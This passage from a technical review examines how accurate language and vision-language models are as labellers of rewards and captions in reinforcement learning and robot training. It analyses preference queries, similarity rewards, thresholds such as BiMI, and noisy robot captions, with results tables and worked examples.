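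Klissarov and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty for repeated messages in NetHack with an instruction in the prompt to prefer varied play. The instruction worked only when they kept collecting preferences during training and let the reward model see sequences of observations. Performance collapsed with a fixed set of preferences or with rewards based on single observations. Labels that suit the early policy can therefore become inadequate as the policy changes, even if every label is correct.

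### When both runs are bad

A choice between two moments carries little information if neither is clearly better. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this problem query ambiguity. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks from MetaWorld, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. GPT-4o-mini compared ten-step segments, written out as the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target. Each choice is between whole segments, so the sum of the rewards over a segment's ten steps replaces σ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

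Early in training, both segments are usually failures. In one pair from the button task, the arm drifts upwards in segment A, and in segment B it moves a shorter distance backwards and to the left. A person might not know which to prefer either. Tu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that adds up the simulator's reward for each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. The labels matched on 58.2% of pairs, and the policy performed poorly throughout training. The teacher picks a winner even when the totals are almost equal, so some of the mismatches are hardly mistakes.

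RL-SaLLM-F queries the model about every pair twice, with the segments in the opposite order the second time. It keeps the label if the model picks the same segment both times and discards the pair otherwise. In the button task, this raised label accuracy to 64.8%.

The method also has GPT-4o-mini write an imagined segment that starts from the same position as the better of the two real ones but comes closer to the goal. The method checks the imagined segment's length and format, then adds it to the training data as preferred over the real one. The imagined segment can be physically impossible, because the reward model learns only which positions are good and no policy copies the movements. Adding it replaces an unclear comparison with an easy one, between an arm that reaches the button and one that doesn't.

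With both additions, accuracy in the button task rose to 72.3%. The imagined segments improved the policy without changing how GPT-4o-mini compared the real ones. The improved policy then produced segments that were easier to tell apart, so a labeller's accuracy depends partly on the policy it helps to train.

| Task | Accuracy without the second query | Accuracy with the full method | Pairs discarded |
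| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% |
| Open a door | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% |
| Unlock a door | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% |
| Pull a handle | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% |

More than a quarter of the labels that passed the check still disagreed with the scripted teacher. Guessing could explain this. Suppose the model guesses on 73% of the button pairs and labels the rest correctly. Two guesses about the same pair contradict each other half the time, so the method would discard about 37% of all pairs, as it did. The other guesses would agree by chance, and half of those would be wrong. About 71% of the remaining labels would then be correct, close to the measured 72.3%. Other mixtures of guesses and errors the model repeats on both queries also fit the figures, but in all of them the second query removes only some of the wrong labels.

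Across eight tasks, Tu and colleagues report that their agents still achieved success rates comparable to or better than those of PEBBLE, an existing method that used the scripted teacher's labels. In the button and drawer tasks, their agents matched an agent trained directly on the simulator's reward, though on some other tasks they learned more slowly than PEBBLE. Success rates fell sharply without the imagined segments, while training on those segments alone gave fast early progress followed by instability. The results therefore don't show that labels with 70% accuracy would be enough without the imagined segments.

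In the drawer task, the larger model, GPT-4o, gave more accurate labels and trained a better policy. It also labelled more pairs of segments as ties, which is sensible when the two are alike, but it cost about 20 times as much per token.

### Contradictory rankings

Tu and colleagues discarded contradictory answers because treating them as ties made the reward model worse. Lin's *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025) keeps such answers and changes the reward so that they do less harm. This method first appeared in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024).

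Lin's labeller ranks pairs of consecutive moments, and can do so several times. Suppose it picks b over a in a share c of its answers. Writing P for P(b over a), the training loss for that pair is

−c log P − (1 − c) log(1 − P).

This is smallest when P = c. Putting c into the Bradley-Terry formula and solving for the scores gives

σ(b) − σ(a) = log(c / (1 − c)).

If the answers split evenly, c is 0.5 and the two scores are equal. Lin uses the difference between successive scores as the reward for each step:

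r(s_t) = σ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1}).

The score acts as a potential, so the agent gains reward when the score rises and loses it again when the score falls.

One of Lin's test environments is a grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Suppose a labeller compares the moments before and after each of four steps ten times, and the reward model fits the labeller's answers exactly.

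| Step | Is it progress? | Answers that favour the later moment | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the key | Yes | 9 of 10 | +2.20 |
| Carry the key towards the door | Yes | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Unlock the door | Yes | 4 of 10 | −0.41 |
| Before unlocking it, walk away from the door towards the goal behind the wall | No | 9 of 10 | +2.20 |

For the second step, the labeller neither helps nor harms training. The third reward has the wrong sign, but it is small. In the last row, the labeller measures the straight-line distance to the goal and ignores the wall. It makes this mistake consistently, so the agent gets as much reward for this step as for picking up the key, and asking the labeller another hundred times would not correct the error.

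Repeated queries therefore help when errors are random. Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards have studied this kind of noise more generally. A labeller that is right 60% of the time, independently on each query, mislabels 40% of pairs with one query per pair. With ten queries, the majority is wrong for only about 17% of pairs, and another 20% are ties. Lin simulated this by flipping correct rankings at random in a grid with two locked doors. At 60% accuracy, agents earned almost nothing with one query per pair but came close to the best possible result with ten.

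The more common practice of using the score itself as the reward loses part of this benefit. If the labeller can't rank the moments in one room of the grid, they all get the same score, which may be high. An agent that receives this score at every step can collect reward by staying in the room. Lin's reward is the difference between scores, so moving between equally scored moments earns nothing, and the rewards on a walk that ends where it began add up to zero. Lin still needed a small penalty for each step to prevent exploitation, perhaps because the reward alone doesn't discourage such walks. The results depended much less on the size of this penalty than they did with direct scores.

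With real labellers, the method seemed useful but not sufficient. GPT-4 ranked 98% to 100% of pairs correctly in the three grids, compared with 89% to 93% for Llama 3 70B, 60% to 76% for Mixtral and 54% to 69% for Llama 3 8B. Fitting one set of scores to many rankings removed some errors. In the simplest grid, Mixtral ranked 76% of pairs correctly, while the fitted scores ordered 89% correctly. Even so, with one query per pair, no agent that relied on Mixtral or Llama 3 8B learned to solve the grids with locked doors.

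Querying Mixtral five times per pair made training on its rankings faster and more successful in all four environments Lin tested, with the largest gain in the grid with one locked door. But Lin chose Mixtral because it contradicted itself most often, so this was a favourable case for repeated querying.

Direct scores worked better than Lin's differences on the simulated Hopper robot, a single leg that has to hop forward without falling. The labellers, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, were prompted to pick which of two moments showed the higher speed. Lin suspects that these models rewarded moving faster rather than moving forward. If so, the labels were consistent, and the method would not shrink them.

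Changing a game's rules can also produce consistent errors. Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colours mean in Wordle, and the reward fitted to the model's preferences then bore very little relation to good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt made the reward closely match good play again. More queries would have helped little, because the answers would have reflected the same misunderstanding.

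Changing how the question is asked can cancel some consistent errors. If a model tends to pick whichever moment comes first, repeating the question in the same order makes the model look confident. Swapping the order in half the queries, as Tu and colleagues do in one of their two, splits the answers evenly, so Lin's reward becomes zero.

### How often the choices are right

In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) tested models on such choices in six environments. They gave each model a state and two possible actions, one optimal and one not, and asked which would solve the task better. The correct answers came from an optimal policy. The table shows the accuracy of four models that received the state as text. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

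| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff Walking (grid with a cliff) | 33% | 77% | 91% | 100% |
| Door Key (grid with a locked door) | 66% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Four Rooms (grid of rooms) | 59% | 66% | 65% | 75% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 49% | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| HierarchyCraft (crafting in text) | 51% | 51% | 81% | 89% |
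| Robomimic (robot arm lifting an object) | 55% | 67% | 55% | 56% |

Random choice would give 50%. A model could score lower by giving unusable answers, which Li and Zhong counted as wrong. The smaller models also tended to pick the first option, a bias that was much weaker in the larger ones. Reasoning helped more than size in four of the six environments, where QwQ beat the larger Llama model.

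On the robot arm, the reasoning models did little better than chance. The short text, which lists positions and movements as numbers, describes a moving arm badly. Models often used the right formula for the gripper's next position but calculated it wrongly. Four models that received a camera image instead chose correctly 70% to 82% of the time. In Door Key, where a short text describes the grid well, the same four models chose correctly only 39% to 61% of the time from images, partly because the weaker ones misread which way the agent was facing and where the walls were.

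Labels may be less accurate at the start of training than these figures suggest, though stronger models have since appeared. Except in Cliff Walking, the states in the table came from an expert's runs, but a new policy behaves in the confused ways that gave Tu and colleagues so much trouble. Li and Zhong did not train agents on the labels, so their results don't show how accurate the labels must be to train a policy.

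Explaining the rules of the environment helped the larger models most. In HierarchyCraft, a full description raised Llama 3.1 70B from 51% to 83%, while the 8B model went from 51% to 49%. Some of the remaining errors were stable misconceptions. In Cliff Walking, the better action follows the shorter route, but R1 sometimes rejected it because its reasoning treated distance from the cliff as important. An agent trained on those answers would learn to take the longer route.

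## Image-and-text similarity used as a reward in games

The reward here is the cosine similarity between the encoded images and the encoded instruction, so the method needs no pairs of moments and no second network to turn choices into numbers. OIR also rewarded similarity, but it compared text with text. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the image-based version. This is earlier work, with encoders from 2021 and 2022, but it traces the errors from the encoder to the trained agent.

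The researchers chose three games that are long enough for errors to accumulate. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys to move between rooms. In the Minigrid task, the player has to touch at least three objects in a set order in a maze of nine rooms. In Crafter, the player has to mine a diamond. Each game came with a walkthrough, an ordered list of instructions. The walkthrough for Montezuma's Revenge had 97 instructions, all written by hand.

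### Paying for resemblance

The agent works on one instruction at a time. At each step it earns a reward proportional to the similarity between its play and that instruction. Once these similarities add up to 2.0, a pointer moves to the next instruction. The total is meant to show that the agent has finished, but mediocre scores can also add up to 2.0. Suppose the instruction is "walk to the ladder and climb it", and each step in the right direction scores 0.4. After five steps the pointer moves on, although the agent has not touched the ladder.

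Huang and colleagues tested two scoring systems. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame. ELLM−, an adaptation of Du and colleagues' ELLM, uses a short sequence of frames and takes its instructions from the walkthrough instead of a language model. The encoders were CLIP, trained on captioned images, and X-CLIP, trained on captioned videos. Because the games look unlike ordinary photographs, the researchers fine-tuned both encoders on expert play, using about 80,000 pairs of snippets and instructions for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

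On test data, the fine-tuned CLIP models looked fairly reliable. Their precision was 98% in Crafter, 83% to 88% in Montezuma's Revenge and 70% to 73% in Minigrid. X-CLIP's precision was 80% in Montezuma's Revenge but only about 20% in the other two games. These figures are rough, because the published F1 scores, which should equal the harmonic mean of precision and recall, don't match the values listed beside them. They are also a poor guide to precision during training, when an agent does many things that no expert would do.

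### Shared words and missing steps

The first fault is that a score can depend more on the wording of an instruction than on the state it describes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but have different results. If the encoders place the two instructions close together, an agent that takes the blue pill gets much of the reward for taking the red one. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement. The same weakness could let OIR reward a wooden pickaxe as a stone one.

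The second fault, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. "Tidy the room before leaving" specifies two actions and the sequence in which to do them. A run in which the agent just leaves, or leaves and tidies up later, may still score well because it contains at least some of the right actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to repeat the easiest rewarded part of an instruction, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected the actions that required good timing.

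To test for both faults, the researchers altered matching pairs of runs and instructions in four ways. The examples here are invented.

| Change | Example of an altered pair |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse the frames | A climb played backwards, with "climb the ladder" |
| Negate the instruction | A climb, with "do not climb the ladder" |
| Join two pairs and swap the order on one side | Key first and door second, with "open the door, then take the key" |
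| Join two pairs and cut one side short | Only the key, with "take the key, then open the door" |

The altered pairs scored high in all three games, but not all of these scores are errors. In some pairs the researchers shortened the instruction instead of the run, so a player who took the key and opened the door was compared with "take the key". That player followed the instruction, so a high score is correct unless the second action undid the first.

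The cosine metric, which Huang and colleagues blame, only compares the vectors it receives, so the score would reflect the order of events if the encoders recorded it. Newer encoders do record the order to some extent. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), a study of how closely video and text vectors correspond, found that reordering the events in a caption weakened the match, most of all for the video encoders that had matched captions best.

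*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) used reversed clips to measure how much an encoder relies on order. The study adapted an encoder to find videos that match a text query, then compared the improvement on normal clips, Δ_orig, with the improvement on the same clips in reverse, Δ_rev. The share of the gain that depends on order is

(Δ_orig − Δ_rev) / (2Δ_orig).

If the adapted encoder gains 10 points on normal clips and loses 5.4 on reversed ones, the share is 15.4/20, or 77%. The measured shares were 77% and 78% on two collections of clips and 29% on a third, so the fault can be partly fixed, at least for retrieval. An encoder used as a reward has to be more robust than one used for search, because training keeps pushing the agent toward clips that score too high.

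Vision-language models that generate text could replace the encoders, but they have a similar problem. In examples from *The Shape of Time* (2026), Qwen3.5 missed differences between a clip and its reversal, such as which way a child was turning. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording a goal changes a model's verdict. Models scored 2,390 recordings of real robots on a scale of 1 to 5, with about nine rewordings of each goal. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as failure, and 4 and 5 as success. When the rewordings described an end state instead of an action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 judged the same recording both a success and a failure in 30% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 61%. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained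 specifically to score robot runs, did so in under 9%.

These percentages rise with the number of rewordings, so they overstate the risk for an agent trained with a single wording. A single rewording changed GPT-5.1's original verdict 10% of the time and RoboReward-4B's 4.5% of the time. RoboReward had an advantage because Jeung and colleagues took their recordings from a benchmark by RoboReward's developers.

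### Worse than no reward

Huang and colleagues trained agents for one million frames with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents also received rewards for unfamiliar observations from DEIR, a curiosity method that doesn't use the instructions. The scores in the table combine an agent's success rates on all the subtasks and can be compared only within the same game.

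| | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the three games, agents with similarity rewards scored 49% (Pixl2R) and 41% (ELLM−) below the curious agent. The gap was widest in Minigrid, at 78% and 65%, and much smaller in Montezuma's Revenge, at 18% and 14%. Agents with similarity rewards also scored below PPO alone in every game, though ELLM− was only barely below it in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R's rewards to the curious agent reduced its score from 55.5 to 17.3, so the rewards drew the agent away from things it would otherwise have learned.

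In Crafter, the walkthrough caused some of the damage. Huang and colleagues found that its fixed order hindered the agent, since it gave no guidance on what to do when a zombie attacked. Even perfect labels would have rewarded the agent for following a poor plan, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the walkthrough from the effect of wrong labels.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the goal was to take a key and leave the room, but a map of where agents earned rewards shows labelling errors across large areas of the room, including rewards for falling off cliffs. In the games without a fixed camera, the researchers compared when each reward came with when the agent reached the goal. They counted a reward that came too early as a false positive and a goal that the scorer missed as a false negative. Minigrid had many of both, which the researchers attribute to its abstract shapes being unlike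 anything in the encoders' original training data.

### Comparing the two errors

Real encoders make both kinds of error at once, so the researchers also built artificial rewards from the game's internal data and added each kind of error separately. In one version they removed x% of the correct rewards. In the other they added a one-time reward of 0.1, a tenth of a correct reward, to x% of irrelevant states. The false positives reduced the final score more than the missing rewards did.

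Using the same x makes the two error rates equal, but not the number of errors. In an invented game with 100 subgoals and 5,000 irrelevant states, with x at 10, the first version removes 10 rewards worth 10 points in total, while the second adds 500 rewards worth 50 points in total. Irrelevant states also outnumber subgoals in real games, so the comparison is realistic. It shows that a given false positive rate can do more harm than the same false negative rate, but not that one false reward is worse than one missed reward.

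A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and another curiosity method, random network distillation (RND). The learning speed in the table is wins divided by training attempts, averaged over five training runs.

| | Learning speed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO alone | All failed | 0% |
| PPO with perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity, no instruction rewards | 0.550 | 100% |
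| Curiosity with perfect instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Curiosity with small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity with rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the fifth row, the agent received a small reward for getting within a set distance of a target. In the last row, every reward was for a real target, but the agent could collect later rewards before earlier ones. It kept attempting the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without having the key. A labeller that ignores order could therefore ruin training even if it recognised each event correctly.

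Huang and colleagues treat the curious agent without instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives, because it misses all of them. It still learned much faster than the agents with false positives. However, this comparison depends on the curiosity reward, which was enough on its own for the agent to find the exit. PPO alone, which also misses every instruction reward, never succeeded, but adding perfect rewards raised its success rate to 100%. They did not test false positives without curiosity. Missed rewards seem to do little harm when the agent has another way to explore, but they may prevent learning when it does not.

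### Why overestimates could do more harm

In the theoretical argument, the similarity reward serves as an estimate, h(s), of how promising a state s is. The true value, V*(s), is the discounted reward a perfect player could expect from s, as in OIR's value criterion. Here reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by γ for each step of delay.

If the agent is rewarded for taking the key when it hasn't taken it, it still has to go back for the key. It is therefore further from the goal than the reward implies, and h(s) is greater than V*(s). If the agent takes the key but gets no reward, h(s) stays near zero, below V*(s).

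Cheng and colleagues had earlier shown that the damage done by a poor estimate is at most proportional to the sum of two terms:

E_perfect[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ] + E_agent[ Σ γ^(t−1) (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)) ].

Here t counts steps, 1 − β is the weight that training gives to the estimate, and Ṽ* is the best achievable value with the extra rewards included. The first term adds up underestimates along a perfect player's path, which stays the same throughout training. The second adds up overestimates along the agent's own path, and it can grow because training leads the agent to visit overrated states more often. The agents that kept falling off cliffs are consistent with this explanation.

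The argument assumes that every instruction is a landmark, something that must happen on any route to the goal, but this was false in the researchers' own experiment. The curious agent jumped straight to a rope and skipped the ladder and conveyor belt in the walkthrough, which is why it learned faster than PPO with perfect rewards. The argument also treats the similarity score as an estimate of value. The proof establishes only that better matches go with higher values, which isn't enough to tell whether a score is an overestimate, because that depends on the score's size as well as its rank.

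The claim that false negatives preserve the bound has a gap too. To drop the second term, the proof needs each estimate to be no higher than the best next step justifies:

max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E h(s′) ] ≥ h(s),

where r(s, a) is the game's own reward for action a and s′ is the next state. If h is 0.8 in one state and a missed reward makes it 0 in the next, the left side is 0 unless the game itself pays something, and the condition fails. It does hold when the labeller misses everything. The theorem also describes the harm from overestimates as having no upper bound, although the proof shows only that there is no simple formula for one. With estimates limited to 1 and γ at 0.95, the second term can't exceed 20.

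The feedback between an overrated state and the agent's visits to it is still a reason to think false positives do more harm than false negatives. This feedback requires an error that the agent can return to. A theory of random errors gives the two kinds equal weight, but in later reports from computer-use training, false positives also did more harm. Huang and colleagues caution that in games where rewards are very rare, reducing false positives does not relieve the shortage of rewards, and false negatives make it worse.

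### One payment above a threshold

Their remedy is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. It accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, and has three parts.

First, the researchers score a set of runs that really match their instructions and choose a threshold q̂ that at least 90% of these runs should pass. If 90 of 100 true matches score 0.31 or more, q̂ is 0.31, and a step that scores 0.25 earns nothing. (Their pseudo-code instead takes the 90th percentile of the true scores, which only about a tenth of the matches would pass. The recall of 95% to 98% in their tests fits the description in the text.)

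Second, each instruction gives its reward only once before the pointer moves to the next, so the agent can no longer keep collecting the same reward by standing still or repeating an easy movement. But a single false positive above the threshold is now enough to skip an instruction, whereas the older systems needed several steps of high scores.

Third, BiMI deducts more from instructions whose scores pass the threshold unusually often. The full reward for a run τ and an instruction l is

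r(τ, l) = max( 1[cos(τ, l) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 ).

The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. BiMI calculates p(l) from the previous version of the policy. It takes the share of steps on which the instruction's similarity reached the threshold, and divides it by the sum of these shares for all instructions. An invented example with three instructions shows the effect.

| Instruction | Steps above the threshold | p(l) | Payment |
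| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb the ladder | 6% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Jump to the rope | 3% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Take the key | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The deduction depends only on relative frequency. If all three instructions passed three times as often, the rewards would be the same. With 97 instructions that pass equally often, each deduction would be only about 0.01. So this part of BiMI helps when one instruction passes far more often than the others, but hardly at all when the encoder passes every instruction too often. It also can't distinguish a label that is often wrong from one that is often right.

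| | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM−, threshold and single payment only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM−, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
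| ELLM−, full BiMI and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score and raised ELLM−'s by 74%. Most of the improvement came from the threshold and single reward. In Crafter, these two parts helped slightly, but adding the deduction left the scores 15% and 12% below the original systems' scores. Huang and colleagues explain that a Crafter player has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to survive. The deduction penalised these actions for being frequent, even when the labels were correct.

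BiMI alone improved the Montezuma's Revenge score by only 14% for Pixl2R and 4% for ELLM−, which the researchers attributed to the game's sparse rewards. It did much better when combined with curiosity, and agents now received very little reward for falling off cliffs.

The curious agent without instructions, which scored 0.174, 55.5 and 19.7 in the three games, is the more demanding comparison. Compared with that agent, BiMI with curiosity scored 53% higher in Montezuma's Revenge with Pixl2R and 60% higher with ELLM−. In Minigrid it made almost no difference, so there BiMI mainly stopped the instruction rewards from doing harm. In Crafter, agents that followed the instructions still scored well below even PPO alone (16.8), because a better reward function could not make up for an unsuitable walkthrough.

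Later systems use similar thresholds. *MARVL* (2026), a method for training robot arms, addresses the small positive scores that irrelevant actions keep earning. It records the scores from the first 10,000 steps of training, sets a threshold θ at a chosen quantile of them, and converts each later score x into the reward

σ(κ(x − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and κ controls its steepness. BiMI needs examples of correct play to set its threshold, while MARVL needs only the agent's early attempts. But its cut-off is gradual. If σ is the usual logistic curve, a score exactly at the threshold still earns 0.5, and the agent can earn it again at the next step.

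Thresholds also work on models that answer in words. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies, found its vision-language judge too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no, so it accepted a run only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) changes the instruction instead of the threshold. A second model receives demonstrations of the task and steps that the first model labelled wrongly, then rewrites the first model's instruction to reduce these errors. The search prioritises avoiding false positives, so it needs a safeguard against instructions under which the first model never gives a reward, since these would also produce no false positives.

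## Robot recordings captioned by a model

The game experiments mostly used labels as rewards, but robot developers often use them as captions for recorded movements, which a policy then learns to imitate. Many recordings come with poor instructions or none. *MolmoAct2* (2026) mentions a collection of 39,350 recordings with only 104 different instructions, and crowd-sourced recordings with labels such as "Test run". Its developers had a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rewrite the instructions in their data. This raised the number of different instructions from 71,121 to 146,485, but that count doesn't measure their accuracy.

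Each training example consists of a camera image o, an instruction ℓ and the movement a that the robot made next. Imitation learning adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of

−log π(a | o, ℓ),

which makes the recorded movement more probable given that image and instruction.

The policy may learn to ignore the instruction. If every recording of a chest of drawers shows a robot opening a drawer, the policy can predict the movement from the image alone. *CAST* calls this posterior collapse and proposes a method intended to prevent it.

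### Captions for what happened and what could have happened

*CAST* used recordings of robots driving, which had no instructions attached. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a sample of images from each recording. It described the objects and their positions, then wrote hindsight captions, which are instructions that the robot might have been following.

Gemini did not see the robot's movements at this stage. It later received them as simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", which a program had worked out from the robot's path, and removed captions that contradicted them. For example, if the robot had turned left, Gemini removed "Move down the hallway on the right". The researchers started with 320,000 captions for 65,000 recordings and kept 65,000 captions for 16,000 recordings.

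Gemini also wrote counterfactual captions, which describe something the robot could have done but didn't. If a robot had turned right towards a hallway, Gemini might suggest going to a door on the left and give the command "turn left". A small policy that could follow only simple commands then generated the movement, and the researchers added it to the recording as an alternative ending. They made 86,000 of these short movements. No camera recorded the new endings, so training used only images from the robot's real path.

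The policy now sees similar images with different instructions and a different movement for each. The researchers justify this with a bound from information theory:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

The left side is the information that the instruction adds about the movement once the image is known. On the right, c is the simple command and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is high when the same image appears with many different commands, and the second is high when the instruction leaves the command unclear.

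Suppose every robot at a junction drives straight on. Both terms are then zero, so even perfect captions teach the policy nothing about language. If left, right and straight on are equally common, the first term is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and perfect captions provide all of it. If a caption indicates the right command 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, the second term is 1.18 bits, which leaves 0.40 bits. A varied set of captions with many errors can therefore teach the policy more than an accurate set in which every caption is the same.

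However, the bound doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. A labeller that always swapped left and right would still provide 1.58 bits, and a robot trained on its labels would learn to turn the wrong way.

### Checking the captions

Eleven people each judged 20 hindsight captions and 20 counterfactual ones. To count as correct, a caption had to name only objects that were present, describe the robot's motion accurately, and get the relation between the motion and the objects right. About 60% of the hindsight captions and 70% of the counterfactual ones were correct. With 220 captions of each kind, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

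Gemini was good at recognising landmarks and describing the robot's behaviour. Its main error was to misstate how the motion related to the scene, as when it said the robot was following a path that the robot had left. A counterfactual caption also failed if its ending would have caused a collision.

The method probably explains why so many of these errors survived. A list such as "go forward, turn left" can reveal a wrong direction, but not whether the robot is on the path or next to it.

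Other projects give the captioning process more information about movement. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) points out that the training data of vision-language models lack robots' low-level motion, and adds joint and gripper positions to the model's input. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Action Intent as a Bridge*, use a program to write the motion captions for robot recordings. If the gripper moves 9 cm forward and 2 cm to the right, the program writes "move front", because the forward movement is larger.

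Ordinary videos of people have no such coordinates, so Xia and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro write those captions. Professional annotators then check and correct them before training, so the resulting policy can't show how much harm the errors would have done.

### Results on real robots

*CAST* compares two otherwise identical policies, one trained on hindsight captions alone and the other on both kinds. Each policy attempted each of 27 navigation tasks five times, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. The table adds up the published results for the individual tasks.

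| Type of task | Both kinds of caption | Hindsight captions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things, such as a wall or rows of chairs | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Move relative to something, such as to the left of a chair | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All tasks | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 |

That is 50% compared with 17%, a wider gap than the reported 27% improvement. A simpler network trained on both kinds of caption succeeded 44 times, so the extra captions helped even a weaker policy.

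Two tasks account for most of the hindsight-only policy's successes in the third row. It passed a pillar on the left in all five trials and on the right in all five, while the other policy succeeded only once at each. A policy that ignored the instruction would be unlikely to pass the pillar on the correct side all ten times, so the researchers' description of the hindsight-only policy as largely ignoring language doesn't seem to fit these two tasks, though it may fit others.

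The researchers also tested the method on a robot arm. The arm's recordings already had instructions, so Gemini only added counterfactual ones. With no distracting objects on the table, the policy trained on the extra captions succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts and the ordinary policy in 32. With distractors, the ordinary policy succeeded in only 19. The published total for the policy trained on the extra captions is 35, but its results for the individual tasks add up to 32. The extra captions therefore made a clear difference only when the task wasn't obvious from the scene.

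### Why imitation survived the errors

One possible reason is the all-or-nothing scoring. A caption that names the right building and direction but the wrong path counts as an error, even though most of what a model learns from it is correct. False relations were the main error, so many of the rejected captions were probably like this.

The recorded driving was also competent, even where its captions were wrong. A wrong hindsight caption can distort what the policy learns a word to mean, but it doesn't teach the robot to drive into walls, and the trained policy still avoided collisions well. The policy can't seek out wrong captions during training the way the game agents kept returning to places with undeserved rewards.

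The researchers emphasise that the captions, though noisy, varied enough to make the policy's actions depend on language. The junction example shows how that could work.

The study doesn't separate these explanations. Both policies were trained on the same flawed hindsight captions, and nobody trained a policy on corrected ones. The counterfactual captions added variety, but they also added data and were somewhat more accurate. They helped, but the experiment didn't measure how much the caption errors hurt performance. Wrong captions may partly explain why the hindsight-only policy did so badly. To find out, someone would have to correct the captions by hand and train both policies again.

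### Experiments with known errors

Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, came closer to such a test. They took correctly labelled recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and gave 30% of them the instruction for a different task. They then tried to find the errors with a program that compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording for each task. It does this separately for two cameras and the robot's own motion data, and combines the three results as

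log p(task) = Σ r_m log p_m(task) + constant.

Here p_m is the probability that source m assigns to a task. The weight r_m is 1 if the source assigns all its probability to one task and 0 if it assigns every task the same probability, so a blocked camera has little influence. The program flags a recording when the most probable task differs from the instruction.

Removing the flagged recordings raised the trained policy's success rate from 70.3% to 77.5% on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. It made hardly any difference on LIBERO-10. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) suggests why. In its tests, replacing instructions with random sentences reduced the performance of two of the four policies only slightly on LIBERO-10 and two other sets of tasks, but more on LIBERO-Goal. If a policy can succeed without the instruction, its success rate is a poor measure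 of the damage done by wrong captions.

The program would not have worked on *CAST*'s captions, because it needs a fixed list of tasks and several recordings of each. The planted errors were also easy to correct. On LIBERO, whenever the program correctly flagged a recording, it proposed the right task, which Holk and colleagues attribute partly to how distinct the tasks are and how they had planted the errors.

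Xu and colleagues tested a more extreme case with the robot that learns from its failed attempts. They shuffled the new instructions among groups of runs and left the movements and rewards unchanged. The robot's success rate at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. At least this kind of training therefore needs some correct connection between words and movements. The experiment doesn't show what happens when 30% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

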